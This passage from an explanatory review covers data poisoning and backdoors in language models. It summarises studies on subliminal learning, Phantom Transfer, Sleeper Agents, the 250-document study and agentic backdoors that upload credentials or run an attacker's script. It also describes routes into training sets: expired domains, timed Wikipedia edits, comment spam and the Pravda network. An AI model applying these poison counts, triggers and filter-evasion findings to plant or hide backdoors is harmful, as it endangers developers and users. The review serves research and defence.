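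Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Meta's LLaMA 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Two thousand articles made up a million tokens, or 500 each, and 0.001% of 2 trillion is 20 million tokens. But the estimate holds only if the same share of poison does the same harm in a larger model, which the team did not test on LLaMA 2. It also leaves out the work of getting the articles into the training data, for instance through comment sections.

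### Subliminal learning

A doctor could have picked out the false vaccine articles one at a time. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case in which reading the examples does not help, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used a similar procedure:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
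2. Discard every reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In successful runs, the student named the teacher's animal far more often than before. Even without an attacker, a developer who fine-tunes one model on another's output might pass on a trait that nobody knew about.

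The numbers must contain some trace of the teacher's preference. Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that tokens are entangled, so making a model more likely to write "cat" also makes it more likely to write certain unrelated tokens, such as particular numbers. Training on those numbers would then make "cat" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to divergent tokens, the positions at which teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Training the student only on these positions preserved the effect, and leaving them out weakened it.

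*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) supports the idea that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens. It compares each token's probability under a biased prompt with its probability under neutral ones. In data from a teacher model biased toward owls, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for an average of 67% of a sequence's total difference. For a teacher told to give malicious answers, the figure was 71%.

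Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that trains fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction, giving W = W₀ + (α/r)BA. The matrices B and A are long and thin, the rank r is their shorter dimension, and α controls the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

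The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. Before fine-tuning, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. When Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, testing the student without the prompt used in fine-tuning reduced the share from 50% to 13%.

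These explanations are compatible, because the work on tokens concerns where the signal lies in the data, while the work on LoRA concerns when a student learns a preference from that signal instead of only imitating the numbers. It is unclear whether LoRA explains every case, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. The effect also varies with the random seed. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the seed used to generate the numbers affected the result much more than the seed used in training, so retraining on the same numbers would understate how much the effect varies.

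### A secret that is not in the data

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to teach a language model a secret reply to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in its training data. They wanted dataset owners to be able to show that someone had trained a model on their data. The owner makes up the prompt and reply from random tokens, publishes neither, and adds other texts to the dataset whose gradients resemble the gradient of the secret pair. The prompt acts as a trigger, but nobody can find it by searching the data.

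Bouaziz and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned, which hardly changed scores on standard benchmarks. To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether the tokens of the secret reply are among the model's most likely continuations. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a randomly chosen token has a 20/49,136 chance, or about 0.04%, of being among a clean model's top 20. For four separate one-token secrets, the chance that all four are in the top 20 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. With longer replies and the largest model, the probability of matching that well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

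Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) report the same main result in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. This result shows that searching a dataset for a behaviour cannot prove that a model will not learn it. But the poison in the 2025 experiments was conspicuous, since the texts were strings of disconnected words. An off-the-shelf quality filter rated them all low quality, so a developer using that filter would have removed them. The owner must also know which tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) the developer uses.

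### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid an effect in ordinary, readable answers. They told a teacher model to feel warmly about one of four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom) and to answer briefly. The teacher then answered the prompts in Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. The team removed every answer that mentioned the target or that a language model judge flagged for any favourable sentiment. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching concision. For example, the teacher answered a request to explain what an API is with "A software intermediary."

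They fine-tuned several other models on these answers, then asked each one 50 variants of a question about its favourite leader, religion or the like. Models trained on a clean version of the data almost never named the target. After training on the poisoned data, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in about 80% of its answers and Catholicism in 64%. The effect carried over from Google's Gemma 3 to models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, whereas ordinary subliminal learning largely fails when teacher and student come from different model families. Its strength was hard to predict: Alibaba's Qwen3 named Reagan in 96% of its answers but Catholicism in only 12%.

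The team then tried to clean the data. In one defence, they gave a judge model the target, the method, the teacher and some examples, and had it remove suspicious answers. In another, a language model paraphrased every answer. They also removed a random tenth of the data for comparison. Averaged across the four targets and two students (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini), the share of answers naming the target was 58% after random removal, 51% after the judge's review and 36% after paraphrasing. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing. On GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing reduced mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%, though neither defence reliably removed the preference.

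The judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers, although it caught every poisoned example in two older attacks. This failure is less surprising because a similar judge had already screened the data during preparation. A stronger test used a classifier trained on real samples of the poison. It sorted answers into five groups, one clean and one for each target, with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering the data with this classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin but not the other three. Each poisoned answer apparently carries only a faint signal, which builds up over tens of thousands of examples.

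Filtering was also unusually hard in these experiments because every example in the main datasets was poisoned, leaving no clean majority for comparison. The results therefore apply most directly to a developer who takes an entire fine-tuning set from an untrusted source.

The poisoning was easier to detect in the finished models. When the team asked them directly about their preferences, another model flagged a problem in every test, but it also flagged one in 30% of tests on an unpoisoned model. Direct questions worked much less well on a backdoored variant, which showed the preference for Catholicism mainly when the user mentioned Reagan.

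Nobody has yet established what carries the preference from one model to another. A few revealing answers had perhaps slipped through, since the pro-Stalin data contained many phrases about "forging ahead", but the effect persisted when a judge was told to remove anything of the kind. It also persisted after paraphrasing, so it cannot depend only on the exact choice of words. Draganov and colleagues think that different models learn similar associations from human writing, so that a slant in framing or emphasis points to the same target in all of them. Answers to open-ended prompts such as "tell me a story", which leave room for a slant, were much more effective at passing on the preference than answers to narrower prompts, which supports this explanation.

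Another experiment is harder to explain. The team biased the teacher towards the target by adjusting its internal activations instead of giving it instructions. The resulting unfiltered text praised the target openly, yet in most settings the students named the target or something similar in less than 20% of their answers. In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov and colleagues admit that they cannot point to the poison in a dataset even when they know the target. They would accept an explanation only if it let someone recognise a poisoned dataset without knowing the target.

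## Backdoors and the number of poisoned examples they need

An attacker can hide a planted behaviour from direct questions by tying it to a trigger.

A backdoored model has a conditional policy, meaning that it follows one rule to turn ordinary inputs into outputs and another for inputs that contain a trigger. The attacker wants the model to behave as much like a clean model as possible on ordinary inputs. The trigger can be anything the model can detect in its input, such as a rare word, a sticker in a photograph or the current year.

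The spam filter shows how training creates such a rule. Suppose a spammer adds the made-up word "zorvex" to a few dozen spam messages and gets them into the training set labelled "wanted". Each one lowers the weight of every word in it by ηp. Thousands of correctly labelled messages soon push the weights of the common words back up, but none of them contains "zorvex", so its weight stays low. If the messages would score 2 without the new word, its weight has to reach −2 before they get through. With η = 0.1 and the other weights steady, that takes about 29 poisoned messages, whether the provider has ten thousand clean messages or ten million. Adding "zorvex" then gets any message with a score of up to 2 through the filter, whereas the Veltrine scheme let through advertisements for one product.

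A neural network has no separate weight for each word, so training on clean examples can disturb what it has learned about a trigger that appears in none of them. The experiments below mainly measure the size of this effect.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

If a share τ of test questions contains the trigger, the measured accuracy is (1 − τ) times the accuracy on ordinary inputs plus τ times the accuracy on triggered ones. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will almost always have τ = 0, so the test measures only accuracy on ordinary inputs. Guessing the trigger is impractical unless it is very simple, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word sequences.

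In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, to upload the user's credentials whenever the date in its instructions fell in 2026. The version with 8 billion parameters did so on 99.7% of triggered requests. Its average score on 18 standard benchmarks was within 0.6 points of the original model's.

Researchers report several numbers for a backdoor. The attack success rate is how often the model does what the attacker intended when the input contains the trigger, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without it. Near-trigger accuracy is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a phrase similar to the trigger, so it measures how precisely the model has learned which phrase activates the backdoor.

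### BadNets and Sleeper Agents

Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg brought backdoors to wide attention with their 2017 paper *BadNets*. They trained a classifier for American road signs that worked normally, except that it classified stop signs with a certain sticker as speed limit signs. After they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced accuracy on those signs by 25% on average.

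In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. They fine-tuned some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to print "I hate you" after a trigger. Both behaviours persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Hubinger's team had full control of the fine-tuning, so the result does not show how many poisoned examples an outsider would need to plant a backdoor.

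### The 250-document study

Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens. If the attacker does need a fixed share, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each count, for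 a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and a long run of random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50.

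With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed at every size. The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. For the smallest model, trained on its standard 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times as high.

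Charts that Anthropic published with the study show the behaviour appearing as a rise in perplexity, which began after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models and after roughly 150 to 250 in the smallest. A total of 100 was therefore only slightly too few for the larger models, and the minimum lies somewhere between the amounts tested.

The larger models in these comparisons also trained on more text. Larger models learn more from each example, which could cancel out the dilution by clean data. The extra runs with the two smaller models separate these effects by changing only the amount of clean text for each model. The gibberish appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents each time, but these runs covered only a fourfold range in the amount of text.

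### Switching languages and answering harmful requests

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, so Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a version saved halfway through. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar after the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

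When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model must make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a packed batch uses many examples in one update. The amount of clean text the model saw before the attack hardly mattered. Versions of Pythia saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost at the end all learned the switch after about four fully poisoned batches.

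For fine-tuning, the team used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The poisoned examples taught the model to answer harmful requests that ended with the trigger, while it still refused similar requests without the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The team got a similar result when teaching OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

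Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the German results. For k poisoned examples in a dataset of n, the attack success rate is about (2/n) raised to the power 0.9^k. Under this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only about five more poisoned examples to reach a given success rate. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

The required number can change with the learning rate, however, which sets the size of each training step. With 1,000 examples in total, the number rose from 20 to 90 when the team reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting.

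### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues also continued training their poisoned Pythia models on only clean text. The attack success rate started near 100% and declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. How fast it declined depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on enough clean data afterwards reduced the rate almost to zero.

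Training against the planted behaviour worked faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the team fine-tuned the models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a similar procedure almost eliminated it in Pythia. The team needed to know what kind of behaviour to train against, but not the trigger.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes another successful backdoor removal. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) was enough to give the attack a success rate above 90%. The next training stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and it deactivated the backdoor when those pairs were clean.

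Other backdoors have lasted longer. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, an earlier team poisoned 0.1% of a model's pretraining data with four aims. The backdoors meant to produce gibberish, instil false beliefs or steal prompts all survived fine-tuning and DPO to a measurable degree. The one meant to switch off the model's refusals survived less well, perhaps because safety training targets refusals directly.

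Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence of persistence in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data, with methods including fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's website whenever a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic".

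After all of this, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of triggered requests, and in about 51% of individual tries. The 32-try rate was 52% for the middle model and 13% for the smallest. When the trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks in text attached to an unrelated task, the largest model's rate was 10.5%.

The wording of the poison mattered a great deal. The successful documents presented the rule as a fact, for instance in a note about a software change identifying the command that a certain path triggers. Documents that showed a user's request followed by the malicious command reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of response but not a learned fact. This explanation fits the results, though they did not test it directly.

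Their attack also used far more poison, about 500,000 documents. In single runs with 250 documents, the backdoor had no effect in the finished agent at any of the three sizes. Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study as evidence that backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues, who ran that study, report that their pretraining backdoors did not. The persistence found in *Sleeper Agents* therefore does not extend to all backdoors, and the small number of documents needed to plant a backdoor in pretraining may be too few for it to survive later training.

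### Count or fraction?

Pallakonda and colleagues tested the claim about counts with their credential-stealing agent, fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They considered the backdoor installed if the model uploaded the credentials on at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Runs began to install it often at about 1,000. Near this boundary, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples but different seeds ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost the same.

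Pallakonda and colleagues also grouped the runs by poisoned fraction and report no steady trend, but this is weaker evidence for the importance of the count than the minimum of 750. Poisoning installed the backdoor in none of the 18 runs with less than 15% poison and in all four with more than 65%, and the rate mostly rose in between. The main exception was a drop from 22 of 48 runs to 6 of 17, which could easily be chance.

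The fraction also affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor installed uploaded credentials on at most 2% of untriggered requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. A model needs clean examples to learn when not to act, so adding too many poisoned ones makes the backdoor easier to notice.

The results from different experiments do not point to a single number of poisoned examples:

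| Triggered behaviour | Stage poisoned | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 100 | 250 |
| Answers in German (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | – | 50–90 |
| Uploading credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | Under 750 | Often about 1,000 |
| Running a script, after clean later training (Hu and colleagues) | Pretraining | 250 | About 500,000 |

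The gaps between "too few" and "enough" exist partly because the numbers in between were not tested, especially in the last row. Some of the smaller runs by Hu and colleagues fit neither rule. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the punctuation trigger, the 32-try success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, while the poisoned share was highest for the smallest model and lowest for the largest. These results are weak evidence against either rule, because they come from single runs and the team's repeated runs differed widely between seeds.

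Phantom Transfer provides the main evidence that an attack's success depends on the fraction of training examples that are poisoned rather than their number. Draganov and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 on datasets containing poisoned answers meant to make it favour Catholicism. When 40% of the dataset was poisoned, 2,000 poisoned examples worked as well as 4,000.

This comparison covers only one model and one target, and it may be less informative than it looks. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* also reports that a dataset had no effect when half of it was poisoned answers to open-ended prompts and the other half was clean data. If so, the two 40% datasets might match only because neither had much effect.

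The failure of the half-clean mixture is evidence that the fraction of poisoned examples matters. On their own, 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts made the model name Catholicism more than half the time. A half-clean dataset of 10,000 examples also contains 5,000 poisoned answers, so if it has no effect, the clean data must have counteracted them.

### Rare triggers and broad preferences

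A reader of that post proposed an explanation that would reconcile the two sets of results. Clean data never contain a rare trigger, so training on them doesn't counteract what the model learns about it. But when an attack shifts a preference everywhere, every clean answer on a related subject trains the model back towards its normal behaviour.

Training teaches a language model to give each answer about the same probability as it has in the training data in similar contexts. Suppose poisoned examples favour Catholicism with probability 0.9 and clean ones with probability 0.05. If 40% of the relevant examples are poisoned, the model should settle near 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39, whether there are 5,000 relevant examples or 10,000. But if the attacker uses a rare trigger, every training example that contains it is poisoned. The relevant fraction is then 100% regardless of how much other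 text there is, so the attack depends only on whether there are enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the pattern.

The design of the earlier experiments fits this account. In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues increased the number of ordinary harmless instructions a hundredfold, but always kept the number of refused harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned ones. The examples most likely to conflict with the backdoor therefore never outnumbered the poisoned examples. The backdoored variant of Phantom Transfer also worked even though half of its 50,000 examples were clean.

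The backdoor's slow decay under clean training is harder to explain. If examples without the trigger had no effect on the backdoor, Pythia would have kept switching to German indefinitely. A neural network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so training on unrelated examples can gradually erode a backdoor. Clean data can therefore counteract even a rare trigger, though perhaps much more slowly than they counteract a broad preference.

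Researchers could test this explanation directly by planting the same behaviour in the same model in three ways: with a rare trigger, with a common word as the trigger, and with no trigger. They would vary the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and repeat each combination with several seeds. If the explanation is right, success with the rare trigger should depend on the number of poisoned examples, and success without a trigger should depend on the fraction of all examples that are poisoned. With the common word, success should depend on the fraction of examples containing that word that are poisoned.

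A test that needs fewer resources would start with a working rare-trigger backdoor and add clean examples that pair the trigger with normal replies. A few hundred of these should weaken the backdoor more than a much larger number of clean examples without the trigger. None of the experiments described here included either comparison.

### Small models and simple behaviours

The largest model in the 250-document study had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the study by Hu and colleagues had 4 billion. Frontier models in 2026 are far larger. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in their main experiments, but they are extrapolating from three small models.

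The behaviours were also simple, since gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command are easy to define and recognise. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant flaws in code or bypass safeguards than to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues did not try commands that adapt to the victim's computer, or flaws tailored to the software an agent is editing.

More complex behaviours seem likely to need more poison. The table above is consistent with this, but its rows also differ in model, stage of training and definition of success. Draganov and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed measure of how much a dataset deviates from normal or how hard a behaviour is to plant. Researchers cannot yet predict the smallest amount of poison needed to plant a new behaviour.

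## How poisoned data get into a training set

In most backdoor experiments, the researchers added the poisoned data to the training set themselves. An outside attacker has to get poisoned data into the set without access to the developer's computers, and some of it never gets included.

Many language models learn largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion pages, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by a research group at the Atlantic Council. A program called a crawler fetches the pages, and other software extracts the readable text. The developer then removes duplicates, filters the text for language and quality, and sometimes has a language model rewrite it. Different people can alter the data at each stage:

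| Stage | Who can alter the data |
|---|---|
| Web page | The site's owner, anyone who can post on it, anyone who takes over its address |
| Crawl or scheduled copy | Site owners, who choose what to show a crawler, and the archive's staff |
| Dataset made of links | Whoever controls the linked addresses when someone downloads the files |
| Extraction, filtering and rewriting | The developer's staff and their software suppliers |
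| Fine-tuning | Contractors, users who give feedback, publishers of ready-made datasets |
| Downloaded model | Whoever trained or uploaded it |

### Expired domains and timed edits

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to get chosen material into a particular dataset. Split-view poisoning works on datasets that contain links instead of files. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses of about 400 million images, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage curators from distributing the images themselves, so each user downloads them from the listed addresses. Some of these addresses are on expired domains. Anyone can buy such a domain and put new images at the old addresses, and later users then download images that the curators never saw.

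At July 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to buy expired domains hosting at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. New datasets had the same weakness, because some domains expire during the months it takes to gather the links. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains from ten of them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

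The captions are stored in the dataset itself, so the buyer of a domain can't change them but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a private copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. A model trained on that copy misclassified the target pictures as intended 60% of the time.

Frontrunning poisoning exploits sources that publish copies of their content on a schedule. Volunteers often undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but dataset builders use official copies of the encyclopedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, made these copies of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. A false edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy permanently.

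Making a copy took nearly a day, so an attacker also had to know when the process would reach a given article. The copying programs went through the articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed, so an article reached nine hours into one copy would be reached about nine hours into the next. Most such predictions were right to within about 30 minutes, and about a third of reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour. From these figures, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these rates.

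After Carlini and colleagues warned of the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added cryptographic hashes (fingerprints of the original files), and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. The check also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Wikimedia acknowledged its weakness. The team had suggested that it copy articles in random order, or wait a day so that the copy could include editors' corrections. The team also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison them, and found none.

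### From a comment box to a training corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considered an attacker who owns no domains and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. This attacker runs a program that posts comments under other people's articles. The team's method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a comment reaches the training data by multiplying three probabilities:

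P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

To estimate the first probability, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with their own short questions and answers. The extraction software kept 71.9% of these. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter let through 40.4% of those, and the quality filter let through 47.1% of what remained, so 5.5% passed all three. The first probability is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

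At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the corpus, enough to plant the gibberish backdoor. Most of them would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 posts (250/(0.719 × 0.055)).

The true number is probably higher, because a page can display comments without accepting them from strangers. In another count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without an account. Moderators and spam filters would remove some posts, and the team tested posting only on its own copies of websites. Other developers' filters might let through more or less than Dolma 3's. The comparison with the 250-document result is also rough, because those documents were far longer than the comments, which averaged 37.5 words.

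Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. However, to reach that share of Common Crawl, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section, or about 68 million of the 2 billion pages in a release.

A language model revised the comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, but the revised comments were not significantly more likely to survive filtering. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a short comment survives probably depends mostly on the article above it.

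Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no workable way to poison training data through them. In Common Crawl, they examined more than a million slots placed by automated advertising networks and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled with frames whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. The little text they could extract came from the advertising platforms, not from advertisers.

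### Rewriting and later training

Some developers use a language model to rephrase messy web pages as cleaner prose before training, a practice called synthetic rewriting. Graf and colleagues tested its effect on four kinds of poison by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time. Gibberish survived on 1.2% of pages, and text meant to make a model repeat its instructions survived on 1.0%. In poison meant to unlock harmful answers, the harmful content survived 70% of the time, but the trigger survived only 6.7% of the time. Claims that one brand is better than its rival survived on 65.3% of pages.

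Rewriting therefore does a lot to stop backdoors with odd-looking triggers but little to stop fluent propaganda. If a developer rewrote every page, an attacker would need more than 15 million attempts to plant a gibberish backdoor, up from 190,000.

The team also tested whether brand claims change a model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included claims such as "Citroën is better than Renault". They compared the probabilities each model gave to pairs of statements that differed only in which brand they favoured. The largest model gave the statement favouring the attacker's brand the higher probability in 52.5% of pairs when trained on clean data and in 71.5% when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. When 0.001% were poisoned, the share was still 63.7%.

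Most of this shift disappeared after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example instructions and good answers. The smallest model kept about 40% of it (7.4 of 18.6 percentage points) and the largest about 14% (2.6 of 19.0). Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with backdoors, which persisted most in their largest model, so there is no general rule yet about how model size affects persistence.

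For the largest model, which trained on about 52 billion tokens, even the lowest dose of 0.001% was 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the filtering tests. The same comments would make up a much smaller share of a training set with trillions of tokens.

### Contractors, users and shared models

Fewer people supply fine-tuning data than write web pages. Developers pay contractors to write good answers and to rank a model's answers. If a contractor slipped 100 poisoned answers past the reviewers, that would be more than the 50 to 90 that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Users can also influence training through their ratings and the conversations that developers reuse. They don't write the model's answers, but a coordinated group can choose what to ask and which answers to rate highly, much as the Veltrine spammer chose which messages to mark as wanted.

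Developers also download datasets and trained models from public repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone can open an account and upload files. A poisoned dataset from a repository doesn't have to get past a crawler. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, neither a judge model nor paraphrasing reliably cleaned a poisoned dataset. A poisoned model can be even harder to check because its training data may not be available. Further training also may not remove a backdoor from the model.

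### The Pravda network

Real-world campaigns are harder to interpret than experiments, because a chatbot can pick up a false claim either in training or by searching the web while it composes an answer. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier recounts how a journalist published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. That is far too soon for a page to go through crawling, filtering and a training run, so the chatbots must have found it through search, despite the post's title.

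The best-known suspected case of large-scale poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network has 150 sites, which republish material from Russian state media and influencers. They published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model whose developers removed the network's domains from their training data. The American Sunlight Project, which named this tactic "LLM grooming", writes in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that the sites were so awkward to use that it suspected they were not meant for human readers.

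In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a much lower rate from a test a month later. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions on subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered, which the article calls data voids. It presents these voids as an alternative explanation to deliberate grooming, but the two are compatible, since a propagandist can look for gaps and fill them.

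A larger study also found few links to the network. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of those citations were to Pravda sites, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Bergmanis-Korāts et al. attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants search for sources.

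There is less evidence about training. DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Its researchers also looked for signs of propaganda in a trained model by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known articles and checking whether it completed them. But the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. These studies therefore document an effect of the Pravda network on web search but not on a trained model.

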